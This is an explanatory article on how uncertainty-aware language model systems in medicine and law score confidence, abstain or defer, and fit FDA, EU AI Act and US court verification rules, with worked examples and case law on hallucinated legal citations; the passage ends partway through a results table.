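# Uncertainty-aware language model systems in medicine and law: how they are designed and deployed

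## How an uncertainty-aware system is put together

An uncertainty-aware language model system is software that estimates how likely each of a language model's outputs is to be right and uses that estimate to decide what happens next. The language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. Doctors and lawyers use such models to answer questions, draft notes and letters, summarise files and find legal authorities. The uncertainty-aware part is everything around the model that deals with its errors.

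Those occasions are hard to spot from the text alone. A *hallucination* is a fluent output that is false or that its cited source does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Part of their explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that saw one once or never in training can only guess a date. By their bound, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who tune for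 benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses. The bound is a mathematical result under simplifying assumptions, while the account of later training is an argument about incentives.

A person who asks a model for someone's birthday once gets one confident date. Software that asks three times can detect that the answers disagree. Most of what follows relies on this kind of information, which can be obtained from the model or by comparing its outputs but doesn't appear in the text of an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much is lost in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 122 people answers with the models' ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, readers rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models'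 internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. In a follow-up, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the readers were laypeople, and a cardiologist reading about chest pain would presumably do better. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small GPT-4o) are also old by now.

### One output, from score to log

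For concreteness, here are two invented cases.

In the chest-pain case, an emergency doctor asks an assistant whether a 58-year-old man can go home. His record includes a normal heart tracing but no result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The model drafts a recommendation to discharge him.

In the citation case, a lawyer asks for authority that a tenant may withhold rent when the landlord fails to make repairs. The draft names a real judgment, with the right court and year, but the paragraph cited may record only what the tenant's counsel argued rather than what the court decided.

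*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues for evaluating the whole path such a draft takes, called the deployment policy, rather than the model alone. The path starts with a *confidence score*, a number meant to track how likely the output is to be correct. The score may come from the model's internal probabilities, from a number the model writes when asked, or from agreement between repeated runs. Suppose the discharge advice scores 0.62.

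The citation case shows that someone also has to decide which claim the score applies to. The legal assistant uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first fetches documents and the model then answers from them. This makes invented judgments less likely, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer can fail to reflect the retrieved sources even when its citations look relevant. The lawyer therefore needs a score for "this paragraph supports this proposition", which might be 0.55. A score for "this judgment exists" would be near 1 and wouldn't help.

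The system then applies a threshold to its confidence. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which a system with confidence $c(x)$ on input $x$ and threshold $\tau$ returns the answer if $c(x) \ge \tau$, and otherwise abstains, verifies or defers. With $\tau = 0.9$, both invented drafts fall below the threshold. Developers can pick $\tau$ by hand or, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), learn it from past answers marked right or wrong. Abbas and colleagues observe that any selective system has a threshold, even if it sits in a prompt or a business rule and nobody thinks of it as one.

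Systems differ a great deal in what they do when an answer fails the uncertainty check. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty as a passive metric, a number attached to finished text, from uncertainty as an active signal that changes what the software does. *Abstention* means declining to answer, and *deferral* means passing the case to a person or another model. *ReDAct* (2026), for instance, describes agents in which a small model proposes each action and a larger one takes over when the proposal is too uncertain. A system has *selective autonomy* if it handles its high-confidence cases alone and defers the rest.

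Besides refusing and handing over, Abbas and colleagues list several other "non-answers": asking for missing information, retrieving another source, running a deterministic tool such as a calculator, and blocking an irreversible action. In the chest-pain case, the system should ask for the troponin result and score the new draft. In the citation case, it can fetch the full judgment, compare the paragraph with the proposition, and send the lawyer both if the match is still doubtful.

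The way a system displays its answer can undo much of the earlier work on handling uncertainty. Chanda and colleagues built a retrieval-based assistant for dermatology questions and had 46 physicians answer first alone and then with the assistant's answer and citations in view. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In cases where the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, physicians who judged that none of the citations supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who judged that at least one did kept their own in 8 of 23. The counts are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the groups, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a plausible citation can persuade a reader much as a high confidence score would, whether or not the software computed one.

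The last step is to log what the system did and what turned out to be true. Abbas and colleagues recommend that operators report how often the system abstained, how many cases went to people, how long those cases took to resolve, and how errors divide by severity. For updates, they propose running the old and new versions on the same test cases and counting how often the *type* of outcome changes, such as from "defer" to "answer". This reveals policy changes that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it misses changes to an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

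The outcome is the most valuable entry and the hardest to get. If the man with chest pain goes home and has a heart attack, he may turn up at another hospital. Without outcomes, nobody can check the scores, and users have little basis for correcting how much they trust the system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that consistently false advice may sway people unless they get timely feedback on the truth.

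### Two ways for a score to be good

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps across bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that band has no gap, and the overall error is 10 points even though neither band has a 10-point gap.

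*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. AUROC, the figure from the experiment with readers, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

These come apart completely. Take a tool that gets 70 of 100 answers right:

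- It attaches 70% to every answer. Calibration is perfect. AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can separate any right answer from any wrong one.
- It attaches 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Average stated confidence is 97.8% against 70% right, which is terrible calibration. AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 97% lets through every right answer and no wrong one.

The second tool is much better to build on. Using past answers marked right or wrong, a developer can replace its 99% and 95% scores with accurate ones and keep their order, but no such adjustment can rank answers that all have the same score. But a doctor who sees the raw score would be worse off with the second tool. Calibration therefore matters most when a person reads the score, and discrimination matters most when software uses it to sort cases.

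Real scores show milder versions of both failures. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 medical exam questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration, with an average error of 9.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy (88.6%) and had the best calibration, with an average error of 6.0 points. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested discrimination in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the internal probability of its chosen answer. For the small model Phi-3-Mini, the figures were 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.71. A developer can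 therefore get a more useful score for the same answer by using the internal probability instead of the stated confidence.

### Coverage and the errors that get through

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles itself, without abstaining or deferring. The *accepted-case error rate* is the share of errors among those cases:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \Pr\big(c(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{error}(\tau) = \Pr\big(\text{wrong} \mid c(x) \ge \tau\big).$$

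*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the aim that most designers share, which is to answer as many questions as possible automatically while keeping the risk of wrong answers low. These goals conflict. For example, if a model would get 900 of 1,000 questions right, a system with a loose threshold might answer 900 questions and get 60 wrong, an error rate of 6.7%. With a strict threshold, it might answer 500 and get 10 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The other 500 cases would then go to people, even though the model had the right answer in 410 of them. How much the error rate falls for a given number of cases handed over depends on discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score ranked answers at random, the error rate would stay around 10% however many cases the system handed over.

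An error rate therefore means little without its coverage. When Chanda and colleagues compared their assistant with the underlying models on multiple-choice questions, they included only questions for which the assistant had found sufficient evidence within three rounds of searching. Using GPT-5, the assistant answered 93.0% of these correctly. They made up 45.5% of the set, and the accuracy figure excludes the other 2,648 questions.

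The error rate also does not distinguish a misspelt drug name from a missed heart attack. Abbas and colleagues propose assigning numerical weights to errors where those weights can be defended, and separately capping the probability of severe clinical errors. Gains elsewhere could not justify exceeding the cap. It would also apply within each affected group of people, because an average can hide a group for whom the system fails far more often. They acknowledge that choosing the cap is a value judgement.

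### What kind of uncertainty it is

A score of 0.62 on the discharge advice could mean several things, which call for different responses. Some of the doubt is *epistemic*, meaning that more information, most obviously the troponin result, would remove it. Some is *aleatoric*, meaning that it is inherent in the case. Of a hundred patients with the same normal results, one might have a heart attack within the month, and no available test can identify that patient.

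Researchers draw the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in different places. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available means of inquiry can reduce. Their example is the coin toss, which is the standard case of pure chance but is predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. By their definition, uncertainty about the missing troponin result is epistemic in a hospital but, for tonight's decision, aleatoric in a remote clinic with no laboratory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, class an ambiguous question as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it. Under Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition it would be epistemic,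 because the software can ask the user what they meant. Their definition seems better for someone building a system, since it ties the label to something the software can do.

Neither label fits a disagreement about values or interpretation. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who comes in often with vague, shifting complaints that might point to domestic abuse. Informed doctors who have all the facts can still differ on whether to ask directly and what to write in the record. The paper's examples come from medicine and teaching, but the citation case is similar. Uncertainty about whether the paragraph is the court's reasoning or counsel's argument is epistemic, and opening the judgment resolves it. But two good lawyers may still disagree about whether the court's reasoning extends to a tenant whose lease provides otherwise.

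Lawyers often put odds on such questions, as forecasts of what a court will do. "70% that this court will agree" helps a client decide whether to settle, but it doesn't establish which reading is right. A system that prints 70% beside the legal proposition itself confuses the forecast with a judgment about which reading is right. Delacroix and colleagues propose that the system instead flag the point as contested and prompt the professional to look further, in wording that the profession works out collectively. This proposal has not yet been tested in a trial.

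The table groups the main patterns by where the score goes, though real systems combine them. Only the pattern that shows the score to the reader leaves the whole decision to that person.

| Who or what receives the score | What a low score triggers | In the invented cases |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | Nothing automatic; the reader decides how far to trust the answer | The doctor sees "62%" beside the discharge advice |
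| A gate in the software | Abstention | The assistant returns no discharge advice |
| The part that runs searches and dialogue | A question to the user or a new search | The assistant asks for the troponin result, or fetches the full judgment |
| A larger model | Deferral to that model, as in *ReDAct* | A stronger model rereads the cited paragraph |
| A review queue | Deferral to a person | A lawyer gets the paragraph and the proposition side by side |
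| A check on actions | A block on any step that is hard to undo | The discharge order waits for a doctor's signature |

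## What medicine and law require before a system may be relied on

Regulators and courts in the United States and the European Union rely on people to check the output of language model systems. Neither medicine nor law has a general rule that caps a system's error rate or requires it to show a confidence score beside its answers. In medicine, the maker must either build a product that a clinician can check or take it through device regulation. In law, the person who signs a document is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced the draft. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a numerical requirement. It will require makers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their products are, but it sets no minimum.

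### When medical software escapes US device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software meant for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support* software, meaning programs that help health professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. This guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers where the agency intends to enforce the law. Critics of the 2022 version argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and issued a lightly corrected text on 29 January.

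To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as the waveform of a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
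4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An assistant can meet the first criterion if it reads a doctor's written report of a heart tracing, but not if it reads the tracing itself. Most language model assistants work from text, so their status depends mainly on how they phrase their advice and what the clinician can check.

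Under FDA's criterion on phrasing, software may offer options but not directives. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat qualifies, but a directive to give one of them does not. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it, provided the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a single antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Software still fails the criteria if its maker intends it to replace the professional's judgement. A system with selective autonomy would therefore seem to be a device, however good its confidence score, because nobody reviews the cases it closes alone.

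On checking, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs that the software needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the results of clinical studies and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable;
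- what the software does and doesn't know about the patient at hand, such as missing or corrupted inputs.

Study results usually include some measure of accuracy, but FDA sets no minimum and doesn't require a confidence score on individual answers. High accuracy alone wouldn't keep software from counting as a device. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device because the clinician can't tell which inputs it used, how independent the test data were, or which variables drove the recommendation. In another example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies also remains a device, because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

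The FDA suggests that clinicians should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is difficult with a language model. The model can write a rationale on request, but the rationale is not guaranteed to describe how the model produced the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation fits the criterion better, because the clinician can at least open the retrieved guideline and compare it with the answer.

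People who can review an answer may still miss its errors. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, most doctors who thought a citation supported the assistant's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases but doesn't make it a general condition of the exemption.

The chest-pain assistant fails the fourth criterion because it supports critical, time-sensitive decisions. FDA doesn't consider software for such decisions to meet that criterion, since a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also points to *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the revision removed time pressure from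 the third criterion but kept it in the fourth.

How soon a predicted event would happen can determine how FDA treats otherwise identical software. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will regulate it. FDA also counts software as a device if it uses heart-tracing reports and cardiac blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, an example that nearly matches the invented case.

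A confidence threshold or a prompt for the missing troponin result would make the chest-pain assistant safer, but the assistant would still be a medical device, and its maker might need clearance or approval before selling it. Performance figures matter much more in that review, because the agency assesses the evidence for a particular product and its intended use.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

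The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, such as hospitals, who use them. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell into it, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Articles 13 to 15 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

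Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that let deployers interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no figure. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on its output.

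A confidence score on each answer is therefore optional, though a provider could use one to help people interpret the output. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, but that figure can mislead if the provider leaves out coverage. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a provider using the strict threshold could truthfully declare 98% accuracy even though the system hands half of them back to the hospital's staff. Article 13 doesn't mention coverage by name, so a hospital should ask for it.

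The effect of the oversight duty is less clear. A notice that the software can be wrong might make users aware of automation bias without helping them spot errors. Since Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the overseers catch mistakes, but the Article doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Medical software divides as follows:

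- For medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body, the date is 2 August 2028. This should include most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, since EU device law generally puts such software in classes that need one.
- For software that triages emergency patients, assesses eligibility for public healthcare or prices health insurance, the date is 2 December 2027, because Annex III lists these uses.
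- Software with no medical purpose, such as an appointment scheduler, is normally not high-risk. Nor, in general, are devices that their makers may certify themselves. Articles 13 to 15 don't apply to either.

A diagnostic program sold on its own, with no hardware, gets the later date because it is itself a regulated product. Short summaries of the dates can make this unclear. The law firm CMS, for example, gives the earlier date for "standalone" systems and the later one for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices.

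The chest-pain assistant would probably fall under the later date too. If its maker sold it for emergency triage, however, it would be both a medical device and a listed use. The European Parliament and Council decided that providers of such systems follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. Because the date depends on the classification and this system would have two, a cautious provider would aim to comply by December 2027.

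Two provisions could reduce the AI Act's effect on medicine. The European Commission may limit particular requirements of the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are also exempt until their design changes significantly, so a vendor that regularly replaces the language model in its product may find the exemption hard to keep. One unit lawfully sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Even with this exemption, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

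The high-risk list also has a category for justice, which covers AI that helps a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts. The category includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not include a law firm's research for a client, so the assistant in the citation case is not high-risk when a lawyer uses it. The same software probably would be high-risk if its maker offered it to judges for legal research.

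Law firms still have a duty under the Act as deployers. The original text required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. After the July amendments, they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. This duty might lead a firm to train its lawyers in the limits of a research tool, but it doesn't specify how much of the output they must check.

### The duty to verify in US courts

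A US law firm doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a research tool, but court rules govern what its lawyers file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidentiary support. A court can impose sanctions if the factual claims lack that support.

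The rule is older than language models and does not mention software. In principle, "reasonable" could allow reliance on a tool with a good record. The American Bar Association, the main national association of US lawyers, addressed this possibility in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is advisory, since states and courts set the binding conduct rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if they have checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of the documents and found them accurate.

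This is the closest legal ethics comes to accepting a measured error rate in place of a full check, but the opinion doesn't say how large the sample should be or how many errors are too many. If the lawyer checks 100 randomly chosen summaries out of 2,000 and finds no errors, the lawyer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%, which still allows nearly 60 wrong summaries in the full set. That many errors may be acceptable in a first look at a company's supply contracts, but not if one missed clause could stop a merger.

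The opinion is stricter for court filings. Lawyers have to review the output, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors before they submit it.

The Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong with a specialist tool. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing against an increase in his client's sentencing range for a leading role in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded the trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw, and used it to write a first draft. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. He followed the same process for the reply brief.

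The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also cited an earlier case as reversing a similar increase, when the court had upheld it. In another case the brief relied on, the court had set aside an increase on a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had conceded that he directed others. The lawyer admitted that the software had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft.

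A citation checker that only tests whether an authority exists would have passed all of these, just as it would pass the draft in the invented citation case. A lawyer with a 40-year career also missed the errors during six hours of editing. The opinion relies largely on the lawyer's own account of how he worked, and one case can't establish how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes.

The court held that lawyers must verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tools they use, and said the risks remain even when the tool comes from a trusted legal provider. It also faulted the lawyer for leaving "staff" to supervise the AI's work instead of doing so himself or having another attorney do it. He lost his pay for the appeal and his role as counsel in the case, and the court referred the matter for possible disciplinary proceedings. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write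 new briefs.

Other courts have also punished lawyers for unverified filings. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief and failed to verify it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor for a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. It would ordinarily have imposed a harsher sanction, but he had already suffered professional consequences. The court acted under its *inherent authority*, the general power of courts to police conduct before them, which lets judges punish an unverified filing without relying on Rule 11.

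In both cases, the court also criticised the lawyer's lack of candour, which is a reason for legal software to keep good logs. In *Farris*, the judges ordered the lawyer to explain who wrote the briefs, whether he had used generative AI, and how he had checked the citations. A log of who opened which authority, and when, would let an honest lawyer answer such an order quickly.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court cases involving hallucinated material. It passed 500 entries in November 2025. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and the database can include only errors that someone noticed and a court recorded.

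Some lawmakers want to make the duty more explicit. In January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, a bill that would bar filings from citing anything the responsible lawyer had not personally read and verified. Rule 11 leaves at least some room to argue about what a reasonable inquiry involves, but a rule like this would remove that room for citations, even if a tool's scores were excellent.

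Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine output offered as evidence, not lawyers' drafts. A party offering such output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts. Judges applying that standard may consider a method's known or potential error rate, along with factors such as testing and peer review. The federal rulemakers published the proposal in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule would also need approval from the Supreme Court and time for Congress to object, so on the ordinary timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

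### What the rules ask of a designer

| Rule | Maximum error rate | Confidence shown with each answer | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption, as FDA reads it | None | Not required, but the output should show missing inputs | The clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | None, but the provider declares an accuracy level | Not required | The provider must make effective oversight possible |
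| Rule 11 and Opinion 512 | None | Not required | The lawyer checks before filing |
| Proposed Rule 707 | None, but a judge could consider the error rate | Not required | The judge decides whether the output is reliable enough to admit |

Medicine and law differ most in how they treat users who have no time to check a system's output. FDA treats the lack of time as a reason to regulate the product, since the clinician can't be the safeguard, whereas courts don't accept it as an excuse for failing to check. Doctors also remain answerable through licensing and malpractice law, but the maker of a medical device shares the burden because it has to produce evidence about the product. Customers of a legal software vendor still have to check their citations, even if the vendor publishes excellent test results.

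Device regulation can stop a bad product before it reaches patients, but evidence about one version may not hold for the next, and language models change often. The lawyer's duty applies to any tool without new legislation, but it is mostly enforced after an error, and only if somebody notices. In *Farris* the judges noticed the error, but the client still lost time.

A developer of medical software first has to decide whether to seek the exemption from device regulation. A developer who wants the exemption should avoid urgent uses, offer options rather than orders, and show the clinician the sources and any missing inputs. A confidence score may help the clinician, but it can't replace any of these measures. A developer who wants the software to act alone on high-confidence cases will probably need evidence for the whole deployment policy, including its threshold, coverage and error rate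 on accepted cases. In the EU, the same figures would help a provider write the instructions that Article 13 requires.

The designer of a legal tool has to assume that a lawyer will check every citation, and should try to make each check faster. Suppose that a tool drafts a brief with 30 citations and saves six hours of research and writing. Confirming that a source exists and contains the quoted words takes two minutes per citation, or one hour in total. Reading enough of each judgment to confirm that it supports the proposition takes another 12 minutes per citation, or six hours. Checking therefore takes seven hours, one more than the tool saved, because much of the saved time would have gone to reading judgments, which the lawyer still has to read.

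It would be tempting to use a confidence score to skip the safest citations. Suppose that 20 of the 30 have scores of 99% and that these scores are perfectly calibrated. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Nearly one brief in five would then contain an error that the lawyer never looked for. That risk helps justify the courts' insistence on checking each citation, at least until the scores improve.

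The score can still save time without removing any checks. The software can open each judgment at the relevant passage, place it beside the proposition, and put the most doubtful citations first. If this cuts the reading from 12 minutes to five per citation, checking all 30 takes two and a half hours instead of six. A lawyer who sees only the highlighted passage may miss a qualification two pages later, so the software should make the rest of the judgment easy to reach. Under *Farris*, if the software sends doubtful citations to a review queue, a lawyer has to supervise that queue.

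A tool can save more time when its user isn't required to check every item. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer reviewing 2,000 contracts can test a sample, rely on the tool for the routine ones, and spend the saved hours on those with low scores. The lawyer still has to decide how many missed clauses the client can tolerate, because no rule in either field sets that limit.

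## Where the confidence score comes from

A lawyer can check only the contract summaries with low confidence scores, but this helps only if the bad summaries get low scores. Whether they do depends on where the score comes from. A developer can read the probabilities a model computes as it generates text, ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, compare several of its answers, train a classifier on its internal state, or use a different kind of model that returns probabilities instead of text. The costs of these methods differ by a factor of ten or more, and each method misses different errors.

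### Token probability

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens at 99% each has a probability of only 13%. Developers therefore often use a length-normalised version, the geometric mean. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$,

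$$c_{\text{token}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big).$$

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score is nearly free if the provider releases them.

The score works best when the answer is a single letter. Then $T=1$, and the score is the probability of that letter. The exam questions used by Bentegeac and colleagues were roughly of this kind, and on them the internal probability outperformed stated confidence.

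In longer answers, the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a 20-token sentence recommends a drug, and the drug's name has a probability of 30% while the other 19 tokens have 99% each, the score is still 0.93. The score also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. "He can go home" and "it is safe to discharge him" split the probability between them, so each phrase can score low even when the model would almost never advise anything else.

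These problems may explain the results in *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), where models wrote long answers to clinical questions. For most models, both the averaged token probabilities and their plain product had poor calibration and discrimination.

### Confidence in the model's own words

The software can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, or look for hedges such as "probably" in its output. Requesting the number along with the answer uses a few extra tokens, while requesting it afterwards requires a second call. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that this works even with closed models that return only text.

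A model's stated confidence often differs little between right and wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing questions and two rewordings of each. The average stated confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Less accurate models tended to state higher confidence, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Newer models have since replaced all 12, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

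The hedges in a model's answer may be a better guide to whether it is correct than a numerical score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tests 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. It compares three scores that need only one run: token probability, a stated number, and the uncertainty expressed in the wording. The wording consistently gave the best calibration and discrimination. The study also found that accurate models don't necessarily have reliable scores, and that scores were better on reasoning tasks than on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. The weaker scores on knowledge questions are a problem for medicine and law, where many questions depend on knowing a particular drug interaction or judgment.

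Scoring the wording has two practical problems. Somebody has to decide what number "probably" stands for, and a product instructed to write short, assured prose would presumably leave out many of the hedges that the score relies on.

Developers who can retrain a model can teach it to state more accurate confidence scores. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted that difference into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. On trivia questions, calibration error fell from 42.0 to 7.2 percentage points and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On school arithmetic, which the training had not covered, calibration error fell from 32.2 to 3.2 points, but AUROC reached only 0.67. The arithmetic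 scores were about right on average but of limited use for identifying wrong answers. The experiment used one small, now dated model, Qwen2.5-7B, and included no medical or legal questions.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. To measure *cross-run consistency*, the software runs the prompt $n$ times and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 0.7. This takes $n$ times the computation and, unless the runs happen in parallel, $n$ times as long.

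Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested whether the extra runs are worthwhile. They ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's website. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies each option's share of the runs by the average confidence stated for it and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A gets 48 points.

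| AUROC | Stated confidence, first run | Share of 20 runs that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

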